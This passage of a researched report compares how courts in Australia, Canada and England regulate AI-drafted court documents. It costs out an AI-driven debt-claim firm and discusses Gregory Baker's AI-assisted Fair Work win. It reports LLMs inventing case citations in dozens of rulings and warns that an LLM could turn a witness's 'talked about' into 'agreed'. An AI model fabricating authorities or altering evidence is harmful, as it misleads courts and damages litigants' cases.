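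The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia issued its direction on 29 May 2026, although The Lawyer Mag dates it to "early June". The court's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) summarizes the duties. Everyone who uses the court must verify AI-generated content, adapt it to Australian law and make sure AI has not altered evidence in a misleading way. They should also be able to tell the court which tool they used and how they reviewed its output. The court can disregard the material, order costs or refer the matter to a regulator.

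An ordinary claim for an unpaid invoice would not go to that court. The direction would matter to a freelancer who sued there for unpaid wages, arguing that she was really an employee.

The Federal Court of Australia published its own practice note in April. It recognises that AI can reduce costs and improve access to justice, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI practice note issued by Federal Court of Australia*. The practice note even covers third parties who produce documents under subpoena, according to Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* Tasmania's Supreme Court released guidelines in October, and lawyers who break them may face disciplinary proceedings or personal costs orders, according to Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*.

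The notes have not ended the misuse of generative AI. In *Blame the chatbot*, Neilson (2026) wrote that by August 2026 it had become common in Australian courtrooms and in the disciplinary investigations that follow.

### Zhang v Chen and the Canadian rules

The first known Canadian case of invented citations was *Zhang v Chen*, which the Supreme Court of British Columbia decided in February 2024. In this family dispute, the father's lawyer applied for an order to let his children visit him in China and cited two cases that ChatGPT had made up. The mother's lawyers could not find the cases.

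Justice David Masuhara accepted that the lawyer had not meant to deceive and refused to order special costs, a heavier award for serious misconduct. But he made her pay personally for the extra work she had caused. He also told her to check her other cases before the court for AI-generated citations.

Owens's count of more than 150 such Canadian rulings by June 2026 works out at about five a month since *Zhang v Chen*. The penalties have varied a great deal:

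- In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), the Federal Court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay C$100 personally. He had relied on an AI research tool and was slow to admit it.
- In *Lloyd's Register Canada v Choi* (2025), the same court removed a self-represented man's motion papers from the file and ordered him to pay C$500.
- In *Specter Aviation v Laprade* (2025), the Quebec Superior Court ordered a self-represented man to pay C$5,000.
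- In *Geismayr v The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970* (2025), British Columbia's online tribunal found that nine of the ten cases an applicant had cited did not exist. He had given a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot as his source.

The largest of these penalties fell on a man without a lawyer, so courts do not always excuse people who can't afford one.

The Federal Court of Canada has the best-known disclosure rule. Under its notice, revised in May 2024, parties must declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph of any document prepared for a case that contains it. The declaration can cover the whole document or list particular paragraphs. The court does not hold the declaration against the party, and nobody has to declare a tool that only suggested changes to text a person had written. But this court does not hear ordinary debt claims between a consultant and a business.

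Ontario's main rule, in force since December 2024, requires lawyers who file a factum (a written legal argument) in the Superior Court to certify that every authority in it is authentic. The rule applies whether or not the lawyer used AI to find the authorities. In *Ko v Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt, because her factum cited cases that did not exist or did not support her argument.

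Small claims in Ontario follow separate rules and seldom need a factum. The judge will normally accept a witness's signed written statement if the other side received it at least 30 days before trial. The other side can then test the statement by summoning the witness for questioning. An AI-written statement could be admitted as evidence under these rules.

British Columbia has relied mainly on lawyers' existing duties, as Masuhara did. A claim worth C$13,000 would go to the Provincial Court, which hears small claims above C$5,000 and up to C$35,000. The court is not known to have a general requirement to declare AI use in those claims.

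Other provinces have gone further. Since June 2023, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench has required people to explain how they used AI to prepare the documents they file. In October 2023, Alberta's three courts, including the one that hears small claims, jointly asked for meaningful human control over AI-generated submissions. The Australian state of Victoria later set the same standard.

### Garfield's file in five places

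The table shows how AI rules would treat each document in Taquidir's file in a claim of the same size. The file cited no case law. "Pass" means only that no AI rule prevents the document's use. Every document must still be accurate and meet the court's ordinary requirements.

| Document | New South Wales | Victoria | Queensland | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand letter | Pass, with some doubt if used as evidence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
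| Claim form | Pass | Pass; disclose AI use if asked | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reply to the counterclaim | Pass | Pass; disclose AI use if asked | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Four witness statements | Barred if generative AI wrote or rephrased them | Pass if in the witness's own words; disclose AI use if asked | Pass | Pass if signed and served in time | Pass, but witnesses usually testify in person |
| Trial bundle | Pass; AI-made exhibits need permission | Pass; disclose AI use if asked | Pass | Pass | Pass |

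The Victorian column uses SC Gen 25 as a guide because the Magistrates' Court has no known AI practice note of its own. The Ontario and British Columbia columns cover rules made through 2025, so a firm should check for newer ones before filing.

The New South Wales ban extends to "other material tendered in evidence", so it is unclear whether it covers the demand letter. Read literally, it would cover a letter that an LLM had drafted months before the claim if the creditor tendered it. The court probably did not intend that, because the creditor would tender the letter only to prove that she had sent it. A cautious firm could avoid the question by producing its letters from fixed templates.

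A creditor in New South Wales who asks for default judgment on an undefended claim must normally support the request with an affidavit about the debt. The ban on AI-written affidavits therefore affects the most routine part of the business as well as the rare trial. A rule-based system that fills in the name, date and sum should comply with the ban, but an LLM that writes the affidavit would not.

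Witness statements are a bigger problem for an automated firm, but they come up less often because so few claims are contested. A Sydney version could give contested claims to a solicitor and keep most of its cost advantage on the rest. Clients like Taquidir would pay more than she did, because their claims would need the solicitor.

### Errors that a ban on case law does not prevent

Garfield is not allowed to propose case law, which keeps it from inventing citations, the mistake behind most of these rulings. Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because the other side can search a free database and see that the case isn't there.

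A conversation in a bar leaves no record that anyone can look up. Suppose a witness tells the software that she and the owner "talked about" £2,500 a month, and the LLM writes that they "agreed" £2,500 a month. Because the sentence is fluent and matches her invoices, she may approve it without noticing the change, and her solicitor may have little reason to question it. Yet the whole claim could depend on whether they agreed the amount or only discussed it.

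The other side's barrister may notice it, and if the witness weakens her account to "talked about" under questioning, the judge may doubt the rest of her evidence, even the accurate parts. An LLM can also leave out an awkward message or make a vague memory sound certain. Nobody has reported an error like this in Taquidir's statements, and she won even though the defendant's barrister had the chance to challenge them.

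New South Wales lets a solicitor rephrase a witness's words, within her professional duties, but bars software from doing so. Human lawyers create the same risk as software, because they have always tidied witnesses' rambling accounts and some have changed them more than they should. One reason for treating the two differently is that a solicitor can be asked what the witness first said and can lose her practising certificate if she invented something.

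The ban disadvantages people who write badly or are not fluent in English. Taquidir would probably have found it hard to write a long statement alone. The exemption for translation would help some witnesses in her position, but it would not help them decide what to include.

### England and the Civil Justice Council

When Taquidir's case came to trial, English lawyers had no general duty to tell the court that they had used AI. In its October 2025 guidance, the judiciary told judges that lawyers who used AI responsibly would usually have no reason to mention it. Lawyers who put false material before the court already faced penalties ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

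The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has been considering whether to add rules. Its working group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), named Garfield as a firm that "could be called an AI law firm" and said that a human lawyer oversees all of the firm's documents. The report predates the trial and agrees with Young's account, but the group did not explain how it knew this, so the information may have come from Garfield.

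The group proposed no new rule for claims and defences, provided that each one names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. It expected AI to become so common in legal software that people would struggle to say where they had used it. Declaring AI use might then lead to more questions and delays. The proposal suits Garfield because the firm already has a named solicitor.

In New South Wales, SC Gen 23 requires a declaration for evidence and a check of authorities for submissions, but neither for an ordinary claim form. Its text therefore doesn't support the interim report's suggestion that the state requires an AI declaration for such documents.

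The final report, published at the end of October 2026, made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It kept the light approach to lawyers' own documents and rejected a general duty for lawyers to identify the AI tools they use. Carolino (2026) reported in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that parties would not need permission to use AI either.

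The working group took a stricter view of evidence. Some respondents to its consultation feared that AI could reshape or embellish what a witness remembers. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports that the group also recognised that many of these risks were not new and that cross-examination and other controls already addressed them.

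It nevertheless recommended that witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Expert witnesses would have to give enough detail about their use of AI for the other side to test their evidence.

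Taquidir and her witnesses might have been unable to make that declaration if LLMs helped draft their statements, because "influenced" is a broad word. The proposal is still softer than the New South Wales ban, because it concerns the effect on the evidence and does not prohibit any particular tool. A system that recorded and ordered a witness's answers might be acceptable, but one that rewrote them probably would not be.

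The declaration may never apply to Garfield's trials. Most of the ordinary English rules on evidence, in Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules, do not apply to the small claims track. If the new requirement goes into Part 32, it might not cover small claims unless the rule-makers expressly include them.

These are still recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction and any rule changes. The proposals will have an influential supporter, because Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, is about to become Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales.

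The working group's remit did not cover people who represent themselves, but the group asked the council and the rule committee to urgently consider guidance for them. Such guidance could affect Garfield's customers who present their own cases with documents the firm prepared. Birss has also suggested a strict page limit for claim outlines by people who represent themselves, because judges are struggling with the volume of text these litigants produce with AI's help.

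## What the same claim would cost in Canada and Australia

A freelancer with Taquidir's claim would pay much lower court fees in Sydney than in London. Her £7,000 comes to about A$13,235, or roughly C$13,000. If the debtor fought the claim, a Sydney lawyer could easily charge a third of that amount, so a firm with Garfield's prices would save her thousands of dollars. It would save her less if the debtor ignored the claim, and even less in the Queensland and Victorian tribunals, where people usually speak for themselves.

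### A contested claim in New South Wales

The Local Court of New South Wales charges an individual A$179 and a company A$358 to start a small claim, according to its *Fees* list. It charges another A$56 to post the claim to the defendant, and the list shows no separate hearing fee for small claims. An individual would therefore pay A$235, whereas Taquidir's two court fees came to £800, or about A$1,500.

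A claimant like Taquidir could bring a claim of this size in the Local Court of New South Wales without a lawyer. But because the claim would exceed A$10,000, the court's *Civil Jurisdiction* recommends getting legal advice first.

The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Small Claims*, a guide for judges, describes what happens if the defendant disputes the claim. The court first holds a pre-trial review and tries to get the parties to settle. If they don't, each side files its written statements at least 14 days before the hearing. The judge normally reads the statements and hears short arguments from both sides. Witnesses face questions from the other side only if there is real doubt about their credibility or a serious conflict in the evidence.

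A dispute about what two people agreed in a bar would probably qualify for questioning. A claimant without a lawyer would then have to do the questioning herself. She would also have little chance of correcting a bad result, because a mistake of law is not a ground for appealing a small claims decision.

A winner who has hired a lawyer can recover more of their legal costs in New South Wales than in England. After a trial, the court can order the loser to pay the court fees and up to A$1,308 towards legal costs on a claim of this size, or A$1,439 with tax. The maximum rises by a quarter if the loser unreasonably refused a genuine settlement offer. But a claimant who loses may have to pay the other side the same amount.

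Lawyers' bills are harder to estimate. The Australian version of Sellers's article takes its range of A$300 to A$700 an hour from a law firm's figures for employment lawyers and includes no estimate of the hours needed. Fifteen hours seems a reasonable assumption for the claim, the reply to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the hearing. Li spent about 19 hours on Taquidir's case, and he did not have to write any of the documents.

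Garfield charged Taquidir about £400, or A$755. A Sydney version would have to charge more for a contested claim because New South Wales bans AI-written witness statements. An hour of a solicitor's time with each of the four witnesses would add A$1,200 to A$2,800 at ordinary rates.

The table compares three ways of bringing the claim, assuming that a winner receives the maximum costs and that the debtor pays. It excludes the counterclaim.

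| | Lawyer prepares and presents the case | AI-driven firm prepares, client presents | Client does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for the work | A$4,500–10,500 | A$1,950–3,550 | nothing |
| Kept after a win | A$4,200–10,200 | A$11,100–12,700 | A$13,235 |
| Lost if the claim fails | A$6,200–12,200 | A$3,600–5,200 | up to A$1,700 |

These figures support the access-to-justice argument quite well. For suing to make financial sense, the claimant would need about a 75% chance of winning with a lawyer at A$700 an hour, but about 32% with the AI-driven firm, even at the higher price. Many honest claims based on a spoken agreement must have a chance of success between those two figures. The calculation favours the cheaper options, because it ignores the possibility that a lawyer would improve her chances, especially at a hearing where witnesses are questioned.

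### When the debtor does not fight

Few of Garfield's claims are contested, so the cost of an uncontested claim matters to many more people than the cost of a contested one. A lawyer might need three hours to write a letter, file the claim and ask for default judgment, which would cost A$900 to A$2,100. Garfield charges a total of about A$100 for a letter and a claim form.

Much of that difference disappears if the debtor pays what the court orders. On a default judgment for this sum, the creditor can add up to A$758 in legal costs, or A$834 with tax. She would then pay about A$70 of the cheapest lawyer's bill herself, or almost A$1,300 of the most expensive. If the debtor were an insolvent company, she would recover neither the debt nor the costs, so she would have more reason to want a cheap first letter.

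Low prices also matter more for smaller debts. A lawyer's A$900 fee would use up most of an A$1,000 invoice, and the creditor could recover less than half of the fee from the debtor. Almost nobody would hire a lawyer on those terms, but a plumber with an unpaid invoice might well pay a few dollars for a letter.

Neither a lawyer nor software can make a debtor pay. In New South Wales, a creditor who sends the sheriff to seize property pays A$111 for each attempt and 3% of whatever the seizure raises, which would be about A$400 on the full A$13,235. The court adds enforcement costs to the debt, but the creditor has to pay the fee for each attempt upfront.

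### Victoria, Queensland, Ontario and British Columbia

The claim would also fall within the small-claims limits in Canada and Australia. The main differences are how much a lawyer can do and who ends up paying for that work.

| | Court or tribunal | Limit | Can a lawyer appear? | Legal costs a loser normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Local Court, Small Claims Division | A$20,000 | Yes | Up to A$1,439 after a trial |
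| Victoria | VCAT, for many disputes about services | No general limit | Usually only with permission | None |
| Queensland | QCAT | A$25,000 | Usually only with permission | None |
| Ontario | Small Claims Court | C$50,000 | Yes, and so can a paralegal | Up to 15% of the claim, about C$1,950 |
| British Columbia | Provincial Court | C$35,000 | Yes | None |

Section 29 of Ontario's Courts of Justice Act sets the 15% cap, and British Columbia's Small Claims Act bars the court from making a loser pay the winner's lawyer. Court fees are extra in all five places, though the winner can usually recover them.

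British Columbia is probably where a Garfield-style firm would save a successful claimant the most. Fifteen hours of a lawyer's time at C$300 an hour would cost C$4,500, all of which she would have to pay herself, compared with about C$750 (£400) for Garfield. In Ontario, at C$300 to C$800 an hour, the same work would cost C$4,500 to C$12,000, of which a winner might recover C$1,950. A paralegal could do the work there and would probably charge less than a lawyer, so comparing Garfield only with lawyers overstates the Ontario saving.

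The Queensland and Victorian tribunals already remove much of the expense. A claimant has less need of a lawyer if the other side is unlikely to bring one. She might still pay for help with the documents, but her realistic alternative to an AI-driven firm is to fill in the form herself for free. The firm would have to persuade her that a better-organised file was worth several hundred dollars, none of which she would normally recover even if she won.

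Fees in Victoria depend on who is suing and how far the case goes. According to VCAT's *Our fees are changing* (2026), individuals and businesses with turnover below A$300,000 pay about a third of the full rate, and people with certain concession cards pay about 11%. Since 27 June 2026, the tribunal has charged separately for compulsory conferences, mediations and directions hearings, which can lower the cost of starting an application but raise the total cost of a contested case. Good advice on when to settle may therefore save a Victorian claimant more money than cheap drafting.

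### How many people give up

The price comparison shows why someone might abandon a good claim, but not how many people do. In a 2020 British Columbia survey, 85% of people with a serious legal problem went without a lawyer's help, but that figure doesn't measure abandoned claims either. The survey covers every kind of legal problem, and some of those people may not have needed or wanted a lawyer.

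Monash Lens places most of the Australian community in a "missing middle" that earns too much for legal aid and too little to pay a lawyer. That description fits many freelancers, but Monash Lens gives no figure for unpaid invoices or abandoned claims.

People's behaviour since AI made drafting almost free may be better evidence. If the cost and effort of writing a claim had been deterring people, cheap AI should have led more of them to file. This seems to have happened on a large scale at Australia's Fair Work Commission, where Gregory Baker brought his case.

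### Gregory Baker's case

Baker had taught the same computing subject at Macquarie University as a casual employee since 2023. He pays US$200 (A$280) a month for ChatGPT Pro. While he was using it to plan his career, it suggested that new workplace laws might entitle him to a permanent part-time job. As he recounts in Information Age's *Macquarie IT lecturer wins Fair Work case using AI*, ChatGPT did not mention that nobody had yet won a case under the laws. The university refused his request, and he lodged a dispute in December 2025, partly because he thought it would be funny to see what happened.

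The academic gave the system his emails and his records of meetings and conversations, and he trained his AI agents to check their own work. The agents read hundreds of the commission's earlier rulings to find similar cases. He also used Anthropic's Claude, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*. The university had an experienced employment barrister and a lawyer from the sector's employer association.

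The narrow question was whether Baker was a casual employee. Under the Fair Work Act, an employee is casual only if the employer has made no "firm advance commitment to continuing and indefinite work". Baker had a fairly standard casual contract, but he argued that the commission could infer a commitment from how he and the university had behaved. Commissioner Stephen Crawford agreed. As McNamara (2026) explains in *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission*, Crawford thought that students' dependence on their lecturer made it hard for the university to withdraw the work or for Baker to refuse it. The work was also likely to continue.

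The commission also had to consider the university's enterprise agreement, a workplace agreement that sets out job classifications. Lander & Rogers' *Enterprise agreement classifications cannot constrain NES rights, Fair Work Commission confirms* points out that Crawford followed an earlier appeal-level decision that such an agreement cannot limit a right in the national employment standards. So although the casual employment law was untested, Baker did not need the commission to accept a new principle on every issue.

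Baker learned from AI that he might have a claim, and he says he would never have brought the case without it. Lawyers have been keen to limit what the win proves. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) says the outcome depended on the evidence, not on the AI-generated materials. That may be right about the ruling, but it understates what AI did for Baker.

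Monash Lens argues that good fits between a person, a problem and an AI tool are "few and far between". Baker knew how to manage AI agents and check their output, which few litigants do. He also focused on his teaching in one subject, while less skilled users tend to file every argument the system can produce. *The rise of the AI-driven modern lawyer* (Porter, 2026) also calls the result an exception. Rachel Drew, an employment partner at Thomsons, told McNamara that AI can produce excellent legal results "but only in expert hands".

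The argument is convincing about Baker's computing skills but weaker about legal knowledge, because he reportedly had little background in workplace law. He could, however, make the system check itself. Most unpaid invoices also involve simpler questions than his case did, so suitable cases may be more common among small debts than in employment disputes. A firm like Garfield would sell the checking to people who can't do it themselves.

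It might even be cheaper than Baker's method. Six months of his subscription, roughly the time from lodging the dispute to the hearing, would cost A$1,680, more than twice what Taquidir paid Garfield. Baker presumably used the subscription for other things too, and someone with a simple debt could manage with a cheaper plan or fewer months.

### The Fair Work Commission's workload

Until about 2023, the Fair Work Commission received slightly more than 30,000 applications a year. Dynamic Business reports that the total rose to 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 in the ten months to the end of April 2026. At that rate, the full-year total would have been about 53,000. The commission expected its workload to have risen by more than 70% in three years.

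Justice Adam Hatcher, the president of the Fair Work Commission, blames AI for most of the increase. In his *President’s statement*, he says dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the job market, but stopped doing so at about the time popular AI tools appeared. The commission also found AI-generated language throughout the applications. The timing is persuasive, but the language is weaker evidence, since many of these people might have applied anyway and used AI only to write the form.

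New claims account for only part of the extra work. The general manager also lists several major cases on pay and conditions, and about 1,400 rulings on whether the commission had power to hear particular disputes. The number of people without representatives has risen too, and they need more help from staff. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) gives a later figure of 75% for workload growth and reports that the commission must cut its budget by about 11%.

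As a test, Hatcher asked ChatGPT to prepare a dismissal claim based on a story he had at least partly invented. ChatGPT took less than ten minutes and suggested he might get A$15,000 to A$40,000. A real applicant who saw that estimate would have good reason to file. In a speech reported in Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*, Hatcher accepted that AI helps workers learn about their rights, but said it can give a weak case a "sheen of legal plausibility".

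Employers complain about the cost of answering such cases. Bartier Perry's *Rise of AI slop Fair Work claims* reports significant delays and says unfair dismissal applications were 41% above their three-year average. General protections claims, in which a worker typically says the employer punished her for exercising a workplace right, were up 62% where the worker had lost her job and 135% where she had not. The firm advises employers, so calling the claims "slop" is hardly neutral, and a count of applications doesn't show how many deserved to succeed.

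Baker told Information Age that people who use ChatGPT badly are wasting everyone's time, but he expects the errors to disappear within a few years. He doesn't think the caseload will fall even then, because AI will accurately identify real breaches. If he is right, stopping bad drafting would not solve the commission's caseload problem.

The commission has responded partly by trying to end cases sooner. In a pilot scheme, staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. Early results suggest that this can end many disputes quickly. Since 20 October 2026, parties have also had to disclose their use of generative AI and check what it produces, as Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara explain in *Mopping up AI Slop* (2026).

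Other courts may be seeing a similar change. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings involving self-represented people in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases* (So, 2026) describes this as nearly double, though the rise is about 80%. The court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

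Small debt courts could be the next to see a flood of claims. The State Library of NSW's *The Local Court of NSW* says many people already represent themselves in small claims there, and that the court usually resolves these cases within six months. Extra claims could make everyone wait longer, including people with good ones. A licensed firm would also add claims, but its solicitor could at least turn away a client whose story made no legal sense.

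The best-known Canadian evidence measures errors rather than workload. Owens's count of rulings on invented material includes lawyers as well as people representing themselves, and it leaves out anyone whose AI use went undetected or caused no mistakes. The British Columbia applicant who gave Copilot as his source shows that people there already take AI-written arguments to tribunals. A Canadian with a C$13,000 invoice can do the same today, but without the protections of a licensed firm.

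## How a regulator could decide an application from a similar firm

A regulator considering a firm like Garfield would have to decide what work the firm may do, what its software may not do, who checks the documents, how to protect clients and when to step in. In Ontario or British Columbia, the applicant might ask for an exemption or a place in a sandbox. In New South Wales, where a company only has to give notice, the regulator could use the same questions to plan an audit or choose conditions for the solicitor's certificate.

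The SRA has already made these decisions for Garfield, though it published few details. A regulator should look at Garfield's record first, because how strict it needs to be depends on how reliable the software is.

### What Garfield's record can prove

Of Garfield's 700 or so claims, debtors defended about 1%, or roughly seven, and only Taquidir's went to trial, according to China Newsweek.

One win is very weak evidence of how often Garfield's clients would win. Even if they lost half their trials, the first client would have an even chance of winning. Suppose a regulator initially thought success rates of 90% and 50% equally likely. Taquidir's win should raise its confidence in the higher rate from 50% to only about 64%. Even this gives the software too much credit, because the result also depended on the merits of her claim and on Li's advocacy.

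The other claims offer more evidence, because nobody has publicly reported a serious failure in any of the 700, such as a missed time limit or a claim against the wrong company. If every claim has the same chance p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in 700 is (1 − p)^700. This is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/700), or about 0.43%. So if there really were no failures, a regulator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.4%, or three claims in 700.

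This holds only if somebody would have noticed and reported each failure. If some go unnoticed, the same record is consistent with a much higher rate:

| Share of serious failures that become known | Upper limit on the failure rate | Claims affected out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43% | 3 |
| Half | 0.85% | 6 |
| One in ten | 4.3% | 30 |

The true share is probably low. Most of Garfield's claims end without a hearing, and a debtor who ignores a claim won't point out its mistakes. A creditor whose claim the system wrongly rejected as too old might simply give up. Only the seven or so defended claims gave an opponent much reason to look for errors, and seven claims without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 35%.

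The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one wrong rule in the software could affect every claim that depends on it. An update could also introduce a fault that was not there when the software handled the first 700 claims.

Li found the interest error in Taquidir's file when he checked the figures because he was about to rely on them in court. If the business had ignored the claim, he would never have seen the file, and the court might have ordered the business to pay the wrong sum. The error was small and easy to correct, but it was in the only Garfield file that an outside lawyer has publicly described.

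A regulator could get better evidence fairly cheaply by paying an outside solicitor to read 300 closed files chosen at random, which would take 150 hours at half an hour a file. If she found no serious errors, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the firm's closed files had one. The check would not rely on anyone to complain. An applicant should also have its own figures, since Young told Legal Futures in 2025 that Garfield could "track mathematically" the quality of its results. Garfield does not appear to have published those figures.

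### What work the firm may do

New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) noted that Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000 and acts only for claimants. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, told Thomas that the SRA permits AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law", which is his description rather than the SRA's.

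Garfield's licence covers much more than its product. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists five kinds of reserved work for the firm, including probate and appearing in court. Young has talked about expanding into housing repair claims and perhaps larger debts. A regulator that wants to consider each expansion separately should write limits into the licence or the solicitor's conditions. Otherwise, it may learn of a new service only after the firm has launched it.

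A limit on claim value is easy to check, and it caps what a client can lose on one claim. The local small claims limit is the obvious choice, though it varies a lot between jurisdictions. The New South Wales limit of A$20,000 is close to the English one, whereas Ontario's C$50,000 is worth about £27,000. An Ontario regulator that wanted the English level of risk would have to set a lower limit than the court's.

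The value of a claim is also a poor guide to its difficulty. A £9,000 invoice with a signed contract may be simpler than a £900 debt based on a conversation. The regulator could allow only claims with a written contract, which would give the software something reliable to work from, but this would have excluded Taquidir. It might be better to accept spoken agreements and require a solicitor to take over once the debtor disputes what the parties agreed. No regulator has published such a rule. At Garfield's present volume, it would affect only a few claims a year.

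If the limits were too loose, judges would start to reject documents, and the firm's solicitor would have to rewrite more drafts. Limits that were too tight would be harder to notice, because people the firm turned away would leave no court record. The regulator could ask the firm to count these people and record why it refused each one.

### What the software may not do

The SRA's main restrictions on Garfield are that it may not propose case law and that the client must approve each step. Another approach is to let fixed rules decide every legal question, as LawFairy does.

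Lawyers write and check LawFairy's rules, and generative AI handles only communication with users, according to LawFairy (2026). The system covers more than 70 immigration and nationality routes, and an assessment costs £149. If a case needs judgement, LawFairy refers the user to an outside solicitor.

*First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the first case LawFairy completed for a consumer. An adviser had prepared a Swiss man's visa application under the wrong category. LawFairy identified the right one, and a solicitor took the corrected application to approval in September 2026. She also found further problems that nobody had yet resolved. The case suggests that LawFairy's rules can correct a human adviser's mistake, but one success proves little about the firm, just as Taquidir's win proves little about Garfield.

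LawFairy's errors are easier to trace because the system records the reasoning behind each result. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that the system might miss that a person's circumstances fall under an exception the rules don't cover. The generative part could also misunderstand a user's answer, and the system would then apply the right rule to the wrong fact.

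A debt service could use LawFairy's approach for time limits, interest, court forms and deadlines, but not for witness statements. For these statements, a regulator could let the LLM organise the witness's answers but forbid it to add facts or make a statement sound more certain. This restriction is an inference from the existing rule that solicitors must not try to influence the substance of evidence. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to all the firms it regulates, includes that rule.

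The regulator should probably extend the ban on case law to statutes and court rules, unless the software copies them from a text that a lawyer has checked.

If witnesses backed away from their own statements under questioning, that would suggest the restrictions were too weak. Restrictions that were too strict would leave the solicitor writing most of the documents without AI, and prices would rise.

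### Who reviews the documents

The SRA has never publicly required a solicitor to read everything Garfield produces. In 2025, it described quality checks and closer oversight during the launch. In its August 2026 warning notice, it called for "appropriate human oversight" and a "proportionate, risk-based approach", and reminded firms that at least one supervisor must have practised as a lawyer for three years. Checking only samples might meet these standards, at least for simple letters, but the SRA has not said so.

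Young thinks human review may soon do more harm than good, because a lawyer rarely needs to change Garfield's drafts. He could be right, since someone who reads hundreds of correct drafts may stop paying attention or spoil a good one by rewriting it. But a reviewer who reads too quickly to notice mistakes will also make few changes.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, takes a stricter view. In a lecture in Sydney on 18 August 2026, he said that the first rule of using AI in the legal process was that a human must check its work (Vos 2026, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*). He also warned that a judge with 1,000 machine-made recommendations would come under pressure to approve them. A solicitor who checks £2 letters faces the same pressure, so a rule that someone must read every document achieves little if it lets them spend only a few seconds on each.

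Lund doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for disputes over mistakes where "no individual lawyer exercised judgement". He was discussing LawFairy, but Garfield would have the same problem if it dropped human review. The SRA could still discipline the named solicitor, and the client could still claim on the firm's insurance. But the solicitor might be unable to explain how the mistake happened, and an investigator would have to work it out from the software's records.

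A regulator could test Young's claim by asking the firm to record every change a reviewer made and an outside solicitor to judge whether each change improved the draft. The firm could also insert mistakes into some drafts and count how many the reviewer caught.

Conclusive Legal, an SRA-regulated litigation firm that launched in November 2026, has already run a similar test on its software. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says the system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). The test didn't measure how well the system drafts claims, and Fitzgerald says a solicitor still checks everything the firm sends out. Conclusive's letters before action start at £795, including a half-hour call, while Garfield's were £7.50 in 2025. The comparison is rough because Conclusive takes larger cases, but it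 gives some idea of how much a lawyer's time adds to the price.

Young's plan to switch to checking samples makes little sense for a firm of Garfield's present size. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of claims contain a serious error, a solicitor would have to read about 300 claims and find no serious errors. Garfield receives about 47 claims a month, so this would take just over six months if she read them all and more than five years if she read one in ten. A new firm should therefore have a lawyer read everything at first, and the regulator could allow samples for reminders once the error rate was known to be low. The lawyer should keep reading every claim form and witness statement for longer, because mistakes in them harm clients more.

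It isn't clear how many lawyers Garfield has for this work. In May 2025 Legal Futures reported a team of about 15, including four solicitors and a barrister, but in August 2026 China Newsweek described Young as the only lawyer. An applicant should have to name its reviewers and state how many hours they have for reviewing.

If clients and courts kept finding errors before the firm did, the firm's sample would be too small or its reviewers would be reading too quickly. Young's case for less review would be much stronger if years of honest records showed that reviewers often caught planted mistakes but almost never improved a draft.

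### *Mazur* and who may conduct litigation

A regulator that copied the English licence would also have to check whether its own law lets a lawyer delegate so much of a court case. England's leading decision on this, *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, began with a claim for unpaid legal fees. A law firm issued the claim online, and someone without a practising certificate signed the particulars of claim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026). The defendants objected that he was conducting litigation, which English law reserves to authorised people and firms.

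On 16 September 2025, the High Court held that an unauthorised person could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. This meant that ordinary delegation in law firms might be a crime, and Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm that followed. Taquidir filed her claim two months later, while the ruling was still in force.

Vos and two other judges reversed it on 31 March 2026, in the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). They held that an unauthorised person may do this work on behalf of an authorised person who keeps responsibility for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that the law then treats the authorised person as the one conducting the litigation. The authorised person must still properly direct, manage,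 supervise and control the work.

The court amended its judgment in April to clarify that firms do not risk committing a crime by supervising people inadequately, according to Inner Temple Library's *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* (2026). Coupland (2026) confirmed in *Mazur* that there will be no further appeal, so the decision stands.

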